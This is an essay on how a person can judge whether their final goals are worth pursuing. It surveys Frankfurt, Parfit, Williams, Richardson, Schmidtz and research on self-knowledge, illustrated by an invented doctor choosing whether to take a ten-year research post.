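# How to evaluate whether your final goals are worth pursuing when information and time are limited

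## What is a final goal, and what would make one worth pursuing?

A final goal, which philosophers also call a final end or a terminal value, is something a person pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something a person pursues because it helps bring about something else, as most people want money for what it buys. Philosophers have long asked whether some final goals are more worth pursuing than others, and how anyone could tell. The question also matters in practice, because people give years to final goals such as a craft, a faith or a cause, and usually have to start before they know much about them.

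Someone who doubts an instrumental goal can check whether it leads to the thing they want it for. They can't test a final goal this way, because they don't pursue it for what it leads to, and this is much of why final goals are hard to evaluate.

### Kinds of goals

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, uses the example of a two-mile run to distinguish kinds of goals. Suppose someone wakes up wanting to run two miles. If she wants to run just for the sake of running, the run is a final goal. If she wants to be healthy, it is an instrumental goal. If she wants some aerobic exercise, Schmidtz calls the run a constitutive goal, because running two miles is a way of exercising and not quite a means to exercise.

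The differences matter once she starts to question the run. The health-seeker needs to know whether running improves health. The exerciser can ask whether a stationary bicycle would count as exercise just as well and be easier on her knees. The woman who runs for the sake of running has no further goal to judge the run by, though Schmidtz argues that people can still choose final goals rationally. A run can also be both final and instrumental, which makes the kinds of goal easy to confuse. Gloor (2015) points out in *Means and Ends* that people can mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one when the two reliably go together. Gloor's remedy is a thought experiment that separates them. For example, someone who thinks biodiversity matters for its own sake can consider the loss of a rare rodent species on which nothing else depends.

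The usual argument that some things are good for their own sake starts by asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses the example of helping people in need. Helping is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. If each thing is good only because of the next, the chain has to end at something that is good for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about what that is. Hedonists say it is only pleasure, while the philosopher William Frankena's list includes life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, and experiences of achievement, adventure and a good reputation.

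Something can be good for its own sake even if its value depends on its circumstances. Langton (2007) sets out two distinctions that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard had accused moral philosophers of confusing. The first is between things people value for their own sake and things they value for the sake of something else. The second is between things that have value in themselves and things that get it from elsewhere. For example, someone can want to make a scientific discovery for its own sake, even though their experiment would not be a discovery if another laboratory had already published the result.

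### Ana's case, and three questions about it

Ana, an invented example, is a thirty-year-old hospital doctor who has a month to accept or refuse a ten-year research post. Since university, her final goal has been to make a scientific discovery. As far as she can tell, she wants this for its own sake. She wants to know whether the goal is worth spending most of her thirties on.

Whether Ana's goals are worth pursuing is a different question from what she pursues. The second question is descriptive, and a friend who watched how she spends her free evenings could make a fair guess at the answer. Schmidtz uses the word "end" in this descriptive sense, for what people do pursue rather than what they ought to.

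It also differs from what she values on reflection. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Harry Frankfurt (2005) separates wanting something from caring about it. A person may idly want to flick away a crumb and not mind if the wish disappeared. Caring about something means wanting to go on wanting it, and feeling it as a lapse when the desire fades. People also act on desires they would rather not have. Frankfurt's example is someone driven by envy who disapproves of it and would prefer to act from generosity. So Ana might pursue discovery out of ten years' habit without caring about it, and feel relieved if the ambition went away.

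Frankfurt himself says that wholeheartedness is a purely structural kind of inner harmony, which implies nothing about what a person wants. Someone can care wholeheartedly about something trivial or cruel. The theories below disagree about whether caring about a goal in this way is still enough to make it worth pursuing.

Something can be valuable without being sensible for Ana to pursue. Frankfurt notes that people acknowledge the value of many activities that they reasonably take no interest in, because those activities don't fit into their lives. Ana may think Sanskrit philology is valuable without being obliged to spend any of her thirties on it. So showing that discovery is valuable wouldn't be enough to show that she should pursue it.

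Philosophers also disagree about how much a goal's value matters to Ana's own welfare. Raz (2004), in *The role of well-being*, takes well-being to consist in the wholehearted and successful pursuit of *valuable* relationships and goals, so success at something worthless would add nothing to it. Keller (2004) defends the Unrestricted View, on which achieving a goal can benefit a person even if its object has no real value. If Keller is right, Ana may gain something even from reaching a mistaken goal, but this doesn't answer her question, since she could presumably get the same benefit from achieving something that also mattered.

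### What a mistaken final goal would be

To check a goal for mistakes, it helps to know what a mistake would consist in. Philosophers have given roughly three answers.

Realists hold that some things are worth achieving regardless of what anyone wants. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, defends a version he calls value-based, on which reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving and a desire never supplies a reason by itself. Ana's longing for a discovery would give her a reason only indirectly, for instance because success would please her or failure would distress her. On this view, her goal is mistaken if discovery isn't worth achieving, or is worth much less than what she would give up for it. Parfit and his opponents can usually agree that she has some reason to do what gets her what she wants, but he thinks their deepest disagreement is over whether she can have reasons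 for wanting it in the first place.

Korsgaard (1986) observes in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* that realism easily explains how people can want bad things or fail to care about good ones. But realism can make it look like an accident that human beings care about the good at all.

Subjectivists such as Frankfurt start from caring, and he holds that things are important to a person only because of what that person cares about. He argues that a thing is important only if it makes an important difference, since trivial differences don't count. But then one must already know how to tell which differences are important, so the explanation is circular or goes on forever. Frankfurt concludes that it can stop only at a psychological fact about what the person does care about.

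The regress seems real, but it's less clear that it favours Frankfurt. A realist also ends the explanation somewhere, at something that just is good, and can deny that anything more basic has to support it. The argument shows that both sides need a stopping point. They disagree about whether a value or a fact of psychology can serve as one.

Under subjectivism, whatever Ana cares about is thereby important to her, but she can still be wrong about what she cares about. Frankfurt stresses that people do not choose what they love and often can't trace why they love it. Ana could sincerely believe that she cares about discovery when she actually cares about the company of clever people. Frankfurt also leaves open an amendment on which importance depends on what a person *would* care about if properly acquainted with it. With the amendment, Ana is also wrong if she would not care about discovery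 once she saw clearly what it involves. Subjectivism still can't account for some errors. Korsgaard complains that a subjectivist seems bound to count even a malicious pleasure as good so far as it goes, and to object only to its effects.

Constructivists try to keep the link with the person's own point of view while allowing a stricter standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that any truths about what people ought to do or value depend on what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions. Realists think a good procedure for answering such questions is good because it tracks the truth, while constructivists think the answer is true because the correct procedure leads to it. On this view, a final goal is mistaken if it fails a standard that practical reasoning itself sets.

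Followers of Kant, including Korsgaard, think that standard is demanding. They hold that an agent has to act on principles that could hold for everyone, which commits her to valuing humanity in herself and in others. A Mafioso's loyalty to his family business fails this test, however much he cares about it. In her 1986 paper, Korsgaard describes a closely related view, which she calls rationalism. On this view, needs and desires provide an initial reason to pursue something, but that reason may not be sufficient. People go wrong because they are imperfectly rational, and so act on insufficient reasons or fail to respond to good ones.

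The other camp, led by Sharon Street, follows Hume. Street thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with, but that people are wrong about their reasons all the time. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) retells her example of two simple organisms, one of which values only survival and the other only its own death. Neither value is mistaken, because neither organism has any other value to judge it by. But the organism that values survival has a reason not to eat a poisonous plant, even if it doesn't know the plant is poisonous. A creature with many values can also go wrong by holding one that doesn't withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of the others.

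Greif thinks there is less room for error here than Street claims. Suppose a man values both long-term health and smoking. Each value counts against the other, and which one he should reject depends on which one he starts from. Street would start from the value he holds more strongly. Greif objects that valuing itself doesn't require that order, and Street's theory allows only rules that are part of what valuing is. He also argues that the theory has no way to identify a mistaken value. If he is right, the Humean version leaves room only for errors of fact, so checking Ana's goal would mean checking whether she is right about where it leads. This check is still worth making, but it is narrower than the one Street promised.

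The theories disagree most about a person who has all the facts and no internal conflict, and who wants something appalling. The standard example is an ideally coherent Caligula who aims to make people suffer as much as possible. Realists and Kantians can say that he is mistaken. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture people, and Frankfurt's view seems to imply the same. Ana's problems are more ordinary. She may have false beliefs about research, not know what she really wants, or have conflicting values. False beliefs can mislead her on all three views, and the other two problems are at least warning signs on most versions of them, so she probably doesn't have to settle the nature of value within the month.

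### Two limits

Ana is a bounded agent, meaning one with limited information, time and reasoning power. Two of these limits affect every way she can check her goal.

The first is that evidence about value is scarce and mostly indirect, whichever theory is true. Korsgaard says that G. E. Moore and other defenders of intrinsic value thought nobody can argue for such values and people must know them by intuition. If they are right, Ana can do little when her intuition wavers. If Frankfurt is right, the facts she needs are about herself, but she could misread them. If Street is right, Ana has her reasons whether or not she knows of them, and working them out would mean comparing a great many values and facts. She has to judge whether discovery is worth ten years from indirect evidence, which consists of how she feels after a day in a laboratory, what older researchers tell her, and which of her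 past enthusiasms lasted. The most informative evidence would come from the ten years themselves, after she has chosen.

The second limit is time. There is always more to ask about what is worth pursuing, but the offer expires in a month. If Ana hasn't decided by then, she will in effect have refused it.

Parfit distinguishes between reasons, which depend on the facts, and the rationality of a choice, which depends on what the person believes. If someone falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to jump. Conversely, a dangerous treatment might be the only thing that would save a patient's life, but if the patient doesn't know this, it would be irrational to take it. So Ana could choose sensibly given what she knows and still spend ten years on something that doesn't deserve them, or sensibly turn the post down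 and miss the best thing she could have done. A month's thought can make her choice more reasonable, but it can't guarantee that it will turn out to be right.

Parfit's two examples involve ignorance of ordinary facts. Ana lacks some facts too, but she could learn everything about the post and still wonder how much a discovery is worth compared with ten years of treating patients. This is value uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is worth pursuing rather than about the facts. A false belief about a fire can make a choice rational, but it is less obvious that a false belief about value can do the same.

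## Can reasoning judge a final goal, or only the means to it?

Ana can spend her month finding out whether the research post is a good way to make a discovery. It's less clear that she can reason about whether a discovery is worth making, because many philosophers have held that reasoning applies only to means.

### The sceptical case

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about means, not ends. David Hume called reason the slave of the passions. He claimed that it is not against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1954, in a passage that Schmidtz quotes, that reason means choosing the right means to an end one wishes to achieve and has nothing to do with choosing the end. The modern name for this view is instrumentalism, which Fehige (2001) defines in *Instrumentalism* as the doctrine that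 a choice of means can be more or less rational but the ends themselves can't.

Aristotle does not fit easily in this group. Garver, in a review of Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, argues that Aristotle had a broad idea of deliberation that included most of what Richardson calls deliberating about ends. So Aristotle could make his remark without concluding that final goals are irrational.

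The sceptics' main argument is a regress. Ana can justify the post as a way to do research, and research as a way to make a discovery. If someone asks why she wants a discovery, she can either name a further goal, in which case discovery wasn't her final goal, or give no answer. Either way, her chain of justifications ends at something she hasn't justified. The argument works only if there is no way to justify a goal except by showing what it leads to.

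Hume's example is harder to accept than the regress. Frankfurt agrees with him that the man who would destroy the world to save his finger has made no logical mistake. But Frankfurt thinks people would call the man crazy and mean it literally, because he is ready to do something they could never bring themselves to do. Frankfurt calls this a defect of the will and counts it as a kind of irrationality. That lets him rule out a few final goals, such as death, disability or misery pursued for its own sake. But he accepts that a person with such a goal has overlooked nothing and that nobody could reason with him about his ends. Ana's goal is also nothing like the ones he rules out.

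Even if instrumentalists are right that reasoning can judge only means, Ana can still check whether her final goal matters to her. On Fehige's instrumentalist account, something matters to a person if she would be pleased when picturing it fully and vividly, while calm and thinking of nothing else. Ana's goal could fail this test if she is pleased mostly by the word "discovery".

### Williams on reasons and motivation

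Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, gives a more careful version of Hume's view. He claims that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with motivations she already has, either directly or through sound deliberation that starts from them. These motivations, which he calls her subjective motivational set, include desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to value things, and none has to be selfish.

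Some desires give no reason to act because they depend on false beliefs. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks a bottle contains gin, when it contains petrol. The man wants to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it only because he thinks it is gin, so he has no reason to do so, though he believes he has.

Deliberation can also change what a person wants. She can find a way to satisfy two desires one after the other, decide which of two conflicting desires matters more to her, or work out what would make an evening entertaining. She can picture a prospect in more detail and stop wanting it, or start wanting something that had never occurred to her. If Ana imagined the fourth year of a stalled project and lost her ambition, she would be deliberating in Williams's sense.

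There is a limit to how far a person's goals can be criticized, which Williams illustrates with Owen Wingrave, a character from a Henry James story. Owen's family tell him he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivations would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. Williams thinks the family are saying something false or confused if they insist that he still has a reason to enlist.

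Williams argues that a reason has to be something a person could act on, so it must be able to explain an action. The reason Owen's family claims he has can't explain one by itself, since they think it holds even if he doesn't care. Owen would have to come to believe in it and gain a new motivation by believing it. For the family to be right, he would also have to get there by deliberating correctly. But he has no motivation to deliberate from, and if he had one, the reason would already connect with something he wants. Williams thinks the family can still call Owen selfish or inconsiderate, but that they are bluffing if they call him irrational.

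The claim that correct deliberation has to start from a motivation seems to be the weak point. A realist such as Parfit can reply that being rational includes recognising what is worth achieving, and that people sometimes come to want something because they recognise that it is worth achieving. Williams says he sees no reason to think anyone could acquire a motivation that way, but this won't persuade a realist who thinks it happens often.

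The dispute matters less for Ana than it might seem, because Williams thinks we can rarely rule out a motivation. He says there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion, so it is seldom clear that someone couldn't have reached a given motivation. He also thinks people rarely know that another person lacks a motive altogether. A man may deny any interest in his health and still, at some level, want to be well.

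### Richardson on making a vague goal specific

Richardson notes in *Ends in deliberation* (1994) that people doubt reasoning can change ends partly because ends are tied to motivation more closely than ordinary beliefs are. In another chapter, *Specifying ends* (1994), he accepts a generalised version of Williams's condition on reasons, so he can't answer the sceptics by rejecting it. He replies that they have missed a kind of reasoning. People often start with a vague end and work out a more definite version of it, which Richardson calls specification. He distinguishes this from finding means and from deducing an action from a rule.

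Elijah Millgram's *Specificationism* (2008) illustrates the problem through the example of Aramis, a French transport project of the 1970s and 1980s that cost on the order of half a billion francs. Passengers were to sit down, enter a destination and arrive without changing or stopping on the way. The idea sounds excellent, but the planners still had to decide exactly what they wanted before they could ask a supplier to bid on any part of it.

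A vague goal can be specified in many ways, and a person needs some way to choose among them. Richardson's doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), proposes that she choose the specification that makes all her ends fit together best, helped by a trained ability to perceive her situation.

Ana's goal of making a scientific discovery is about as vague as Aramis. Finding a new enzyme would count, and so would finding a new pattern in hospital records. She can start by noticing that the goal doesn't settle whether she should take the post.

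She then writes down more specific versions of her goal. She might want to discover something new about nature, however remote from medicine. She might want to understand the kidney disease she has been treating for three years. Or she might want other scientists to know her name.

Next she compares each version with the other things she pursues for their own sake, such as looking after patients, raising a family and being honest. She could pursue a discovery remote from medicine in the laboratory, but that would take her away from patients for ten years. Wanting to be well known would tempt her to oversell weak results. Understanding the kidney disease fits much better with what she already does, and she might be able to pursue it from the hospital.

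Her other goals can change too. "Looking after patients" might mean treating the people in front of her, or helping people with the disease do better in future. If she means the latter, a few years in a laboratory no longer look like a betrayal. She keeps revising her goals in light of one another until she can pursue them together and still recognises them as her own.

Suppose she settles on understanding the disease. She wants this for its own sake, just as she wanted the vaguer goal. But now she can ask the research group whether she would work on that disease and whether she could keep a weekly clinic.

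An instrumentalist might object that Ana has only found a way of making a discovery and never questioned whether to make one. Schmidtz makes this complaint about some commentators on Aristotle, noting that a man choosing between ties may never have asked whether to wear a suit. The objection is fair to some cases of specification, but in others the person drops her original goal. Garver describes someone who wants to be a doctor but finds law school more appealing as he sees more of what becoming and being a doctor involve.

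Ends as different as discovery and family life may have no common measure, and the philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought rational choice required one. Richardson replies that people's firmest judgments are often concrete, so they needn't start from a general principle that ranks everything else. Ana may be surer that she was right to sit up with one frightened patient than of any theory of what medicine is for.

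On the regress, Richardson denies that an argument about ends has to stop at any particular place. The person deliberating decides when to stop. Garver remarks that this may not always be welcome, since a goal someone secures by reasoning today is open to revision tomorrow, and some people would rather not take that risk.

### Is fit enough?

Fit among a person's ends doesn't show that any of them is good. A man who lives for revenge and also prizes patience and physical courage may have ends that fit together well. Too many different sets of goals also fit together for fit alone to decide among them. Ana could make her goals fit by giving up the laboratory or by giving up her patients. She could also make each goal less ambitious until none required much effort.

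*Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a doctoral dissertation, argues that coherence, as philosophers usually understand it, can't be sufficient for rationality. A small change in circumstances can change which set of goals is most coherent, so a person who always switched to the most coherent set might never keep a goal long enough to achieve it. For Ana, a new head of department or a cancelled clinic could be enough to change which set that is.

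Constructivists can give a procedure like Richardson's a bigger role. In *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, Reath develops a Kantian view on which reason sets requirements for how people evaluate optional goals, without picking out particular ones. People might have to spell out their reasons, reach judgments that stay stable over time, and check those judgments against other people's. Like other constructivists, Reath thinks that following the right procedure makes a judgment about value correct, so Ana could show that her goal is good by reasoning about it properly. But even Reath requires more than fit, and a realist would deny that following the procedure could make ten years' work worthwhile if the goal wasn't worth achieving.

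A conflict between goals doesn't prove much either. In a review of Frankfurt's *The Reasons of Love*, Quinn suggests that many people care about things that really conflict, and that they may do better to manage the conflict than to get rid of it. His example is Augustine, whose later creativity seems to have come partly from a spiritual crisis in which he was badly divided against himself.

So I expect specification to be most useful to Ana for finding out what her goal is and what she would have to give up to pursue it. Fit would count for more if she already had good reason to trust some of the judgments she started with.

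### Schmidtz on choosing and pursuing

Schmidtz argues against the instrumentalists using only their own means-end reasoning. His example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on something. She decides to become a surgeon and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, after Socrates' comparison of teaching to midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends.

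Schmidtz argues that even if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, surgery need not be only a means for her, because her reasons for choosing a goal can differ from her later reasons for pursuing it. He suggests that he may have nurtured his love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but that doesn't mean he will lose interest in writing when he retires.

Unlike an ordinary further goal, a maieutic end can also disappear without taking away a person's reasons to act. If Kate operated only for prestige and stopped wanting prestige, she would have no reason to carry on. Kate no longer has her teenage goal of settling on a career because she achieved it, but she still has her reasons to operate. Schmidtz makes the same point about marriage. Kate may once have wanted to find someone to love, but if her husband died, she couldn't simply go back to looking for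 someone, as she could if he had been only a means to that end.

Schmidtz builds three models from this idea. In the simplest, Kate chooses surgery because she wants to settle on a career, which is one way of finding things to live for. Schmidtz takes this last goal as given, so the chain still ends in an unjustified goal.

He then adds that having things to live for strengthens people's will to survive and so improves their chances of surviving, which gives Kate a reason to look for such things. But survival is now the goal that lacks a justification. Biology explains why people want to survive, but it doesn't show that they have reason to.

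In the last model he joins the two ends of the chain, so that every choice has a justification. He argues that a bare wish to survive will decay unless a person finds something to survive for. Kate's work and marriage give her a reason to stay alive, since she must be alive to pursue them. Choosing these final goals therefore helps her survive, and surviving lets her pursue them.

### Is the circle harmless?

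Schmidtz says the circle isn't vicious because its links have empirical content. For example, the claim that people with things to live for are more likely to survive could turn out to be false. This does distinguish the circle from an empty one, such as Ana saying that discovery is good because it is good, which would teach her nothing.

But a circle of true claims about what serves what can still leave open whether any of it is worth pursuing. Suppose a man keeps a dog to guard his house, and keeps the house only because the dog needs a garden. He may be right that each serves the other and still wonder why he bothers with either. Schmidtz would answer that justifying every link justifies the whole chain. Kate is better off than the man with the dog, because she loves surgery for its own sake. But Schmidtz describes how she came to love surgery without showing that it deserves her love.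 He accepts this limit, saying he has shown only that final ends can be "rational as choices, not as ends per se".

The link from final goals back to survival is also doubtful. Williams had claimed that people need projects to have any interest in going on living, but Frankfurt thinks this is true only of people who are seriously depressed. In his view, everyone else loves living, and they look for worthwhile projects because they intend to be around and would rather not be bored. If Frankfurt is right, most people's wish to survive doesn't need their careers to support it, and Schmidtz must again take survival as given. Schmidtz could retreat to the weaker claim that the wish varies in strength and depends partly on what people choose. That's plausible, but it would mean that final goals support survival less strongly.

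### Some goal, or this goal?

The bigger difficulty for Ana is that the argument would have worked just as well if Kate had chosen another absorbing career. It gives Ana a reason to have some final goal, but little help in choosing which one.

Schmidtz recognises this and offers some rough guidance. People can have more or less to live for, so Kate can ask how much each possible goal would give her to live for. She enjoys playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her the sense of competence that surgery does. A goal should also be hard enough to be absorbing, since nobody would build model ships if each took a moment to assemble. But it shouldn't be overwhelming. Someone may get more to live for from coaching children's football than from trying to end world hunger, even if they think ending hunger matters more.

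He can also criticise a goal that fully satisfies the person who has it. A chess grand master may find chess supremely important partly because he is losing the capacity to care about anything else. If he had chosen differently, he might have had more to live for. Someone who wants only to be high on drugs damages his ability to pursue other goals. He also makes it impossible for other people to depend on him, and so loses what would have been a main source of his sense that he matters.

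Ana could use these criticisms of particular goals. But Schmidtz still judges a goal by how much it gives someone to live for, and a family feud can give someone that for decades. Ana also has patients who depend on her and work she is good at, so she can't defend the research post by saying she needs something to live for. She would have to argue that research would give her more than medicine does, or that a discovery is worth more. Schmidtz can help her only with the first argument.

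### Starting from what one already cares about

Richardson and Schmidtz both begin with ends that a person already has. Frankfurt thinks there is no alternative, writing that "No one can pull himself up by his own bootstraps." If Ana tried to set aside all her convictions and decide from a neutral position what to care about, she would have no standard for judging the options. Before she can ask what she should care about, she has to answer a factual question about what she does care about.

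Schmidtz agrees that people need a fairly stable starting point, but thinks they can later leave it behind. People start from childhood and outgrow it, and their character changes as they make choices and form habits. He compares a starting point to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind, rather than to the foundations of a building, which must keep supporting it.

The two views can be combined. Frankfurt is right that a person has to hold something fixed at any one time to judge the rest, but over a lifetime she may replace everything she once held fixed. Ana can judge the research post this month by how much she cares about her patients, and in ten years she may judge that care by something else.

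Still, the goals people end up with depend partly on the concerns they started with. Someone who began with different concerns could replace them all, one at a time, and finish with quite different goals that supported each other just as well. Schmidtz shows that Ana needn't keep her original concerns, but not that she would have reached the same goals from different ones.

Frankfurt thinks people can correct many mistakes about what they care about. A person may care about both worldly success and peace of mind, and then notice that one gets in the way of the other. Learning more about each will often show her which she cares about more. She may also find that something she loves isn't what she took it to be, or that loving it demands more than she thought. She can also be wrong about what she loves, and Frankfurt thinks people often are.

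## How well do people know what their final goals are?

Ana believes that her final goal is to make a discovery. If she is wrong, finding out how much a discovery is worth won't tell her much about whether to take the post. Frankfurt thinks people often make this kind of mistake, and Ana could easily make it because her teachers praised her whenever she did well at science. She could want the discovery, the praise or both, and she has never had to choose between them.

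### Theories of how people know what they want

Most philosophers hold that people have privileged access to their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* divides this into the claims that self-knowledge is especially secure and that people sometimes get it by a method nobody else could use on them. Philosophers disagree about what the method is, and each theory implies a different way Ana could be mistaken about her final goals.

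One theory is that people know what they want by observing their own minds. *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation* lists William Lycan and Alvin Goldman among the philosophers who think people have a faculty for monitoring their inner states. If they are right, Ana's mistakes would be like mistakes of perception. She might not look carefully, or she might confuse two states that feel similar, such as excitement about science and excitement about being admired. The theory is most plausible for thirst or a headache. A final goal shows over years in what a person plans, regrets and gives up, so it isn't clear that Ana could observe the goal itself on any one evening.

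Another theory starts from an observation by the philosopher Gareth Evans. If someone asks Ana whether she believes there will be a war in Eastern Europe, she thinks about Eastern Europe, not about herself. Philosophers call this transparency because she looks through the question about her mind to a question about the world. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, notes that Evans may have meant the method only for beliefs. Richard Moran extends it to desires. On his account, Ana finds out whether she wants to make a discovery by asking whether a discovery is worth wanting. If she is rational, she decides based on her reasons, and so forms the desire she reports.

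On Moran's account, Ana is unlikely to have a goal and overlook it, and when she doesn't know what she wants, it's usually because she hasn't made up her mind. He accepts that she could learn of a hidden desire from a therapist. But if she saw no reason for the desire, she would know about it much as she knows about someone else's, and Moran doesn't count this as ordinary self-knowledge.

Ana hoped to identify her goal first and assess it afterwards, but Moran's method starts with the assessment. It could also give her the wrong answer, since she can judge that something, such as Sanskrit philology, is worth wanting and still not want it. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, objects that Moran replaces the question of what a person wants with the question of what she should want. Webber (2016) argues that the method can apply to desire only if a person already has some other way of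 knowing her desires.

The remaining theory is that people interpret themselves, much as they interpret other people. *Introspection, transparency, and desire* notes that Peter Carruthers, its best-known defender, allows that people have direct access to their sensations and mental images. So Ana has some evidence about herself that her friends lack, but she still has to work out what it means. Quassim Cassam also thinks that people learn what they want by inference. *What Do You Really Want?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, distinguishes mundane self-knowledge from substantial self-knowledge, which includes knowledge of one's values and fundamental desires, and suggests that the substantial kind is somewhat easier to explain.

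If Ana learns what her goals are by interpreting evidence about herself, she can make all the same mistakes about herself that she makes about other people. She might have too little evidence, ignore the evidence she dislikes, or rely on a flattering theory of what people like her want.

### Lawlor's example of Katherine

Lawlor gives a detailed example of such an inference. Katherine is watching her young son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. She isn't sure whether this is a wish, a question or a stray thought. Over the following weeks, she notices that when she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. She feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy.

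Katherine tries saying "I want another child" to herself and sees whether she resists it. She also begins to call up the scenes on purpose and look at them more closely. In one version of the story, she notices that the child she imagines is always exactly like her son. She concludes that she wants to have him all over again rather than have a second child.

According to Lawlor, Katherine is looking for the cause of her thoughts and feelings. She asks why she keeps thinking about babies, rather than whether it would be reasonable to want one, and settles on the desire that best explains them. Two signs suggest that she has found the right desire. It makes sense of what she has been imagining, and once she accepts it, she stops asking whether she wants a baby and starts imagining how to manage having one.

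Neither sign is certain. Lawlor points out that some people are so uncomfortable not knowing what they want that they cling to the first answer and try to live by it. Others can always think of another desire that would explain the same feelings, so they never settle on one.

Lawlor doesn't claim that all self-knowledge works like this. Nobody has to infer that they want to get over the flu. But Ana's question is much more like Katherine's, and she could use the same method. When her mind wanders on a quiet night shift, she might puzzle over why one patient's kidneys recovered, or she might imagine lecturing to a full hall.

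### Experiments on the reasons people give

If people learn their goals by interpreting themselves, it matters how well they do this. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people are bad at explaining their own judgments and behaviour. They thought that when someone says why she took a job, she is judging what would plausibly lead a person to take such a job, rather than reporting what went on in her mind.

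In a well-known study, researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but when the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned its position. When they asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone said no.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled how often students gave the related answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Yet students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs as a reason, and instead said that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

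People also credited causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a John Updike novel in which a baby drowns, and cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who hadn't read the description predicted almost the same effect. This is good evidence that both groups relied on a shared theory about what makes writing moving.

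These results don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They admit that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. They also accept that people know more than observers do about their own "emotions, evaluations, and plans". So Ana is more likely to be right that she wants to make a discovery than about what made her want it.

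*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. For example, a shopper could know that she felt the fabric and compared the items without knowing that their order on the table had biased her comparison.

This helps Ana only up to a point, because whether a goal is final or instrumental depends on why she has it. But she needs to know what she wants a discovery for, and the experiments are about causes that nobody would recognise as a purpose. No shopper, for example, wanted the right-hand stockings for the sake of their position. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about whether someone could want esteem for years while believing she wanted knowledge.

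In an older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people wrote essays against their own opinions (Bem and McConnell, 1970). People who feel they have freely chosen to write such an essay tend to move towards the view they defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these participants reported their new opinion as the old one, while a control group remembered accurately. This result is more troubling for Ana, who remembers wanting to make a discovery ever since university. Her memory would probably feel much the same if the ambition had grown during three years of telling people about it.

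### Newer evidence that people know how they choose

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much better self-knowledge. In five studies with 1,144 people, some participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, described by nine features such as size and kitchen quality. Afterwards they reported how much each feature had mattered. The researchers compared these reports with how much each feature had actually mattered, which they worked out from the choices.

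The correlation between reported and actual weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had guessed 0.44 for the homes. People may have partly inferred their weights from their own choices, so Morris and colleagues showed those choices to other participants and paid them for guessing the weights accurately. These observers did fairly well, but the people who had made the choices did clearly better.

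Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that nobody would suspect. Morris and colleagues asked about features that participants could see in a table, and had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Unsurprisingly, people did better on the second task. Ana's question falls somewhere between the two because she can consider the subject of her research, the salary and the hours one by one, but nobody has listed her motives for her.

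Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than the rest. So Ana shouldn't put much weight on her feeling that she knows herself well.

### Does thinking harder about one's reasons help?

Timothy Wilson later tested whether people choose better after analysing their reasons. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues let students pick a poster to take home. Some posters reproduced paintings by artists such as Monet, and others were humorous. Before choosing, some students were asked to write down why they liked or disliked each poster. These students picked the humorous posters more often than the others did, and were less happy with their choice a few weeks later. Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had reported in 1991 that when students analysed their reasons for liking strawberry jams, their ratings of the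 jams agreed less with those of experts.

Wilson's explanation is that people write down the reasons that come to mind and are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter most to them. For example, it's easier to explain why a poster is funny than why one likes a Monet. People then adopt whatever preference their written reasons support, but it wears off.

The samples were small, and choosing a poster is a minor decision. People also know much more about careers than students know about jam, so they may give better reasons. But the experiments suggest a risk in Moran's method. Ana can easily explain why a discovery is worth wanting, since it could help thousands of patients. She might find it much harder to say why she likes being on a ward at six in the morning. If she chooses the goal she can defend best, she could talk herself into working in the laboratory. Katherine's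 method seems safer here because Ana doesn't have to justify anything.

### Choice blindness

Other experiments suggest that people may not keep track of what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. In three cases the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they reported afterwards are included.

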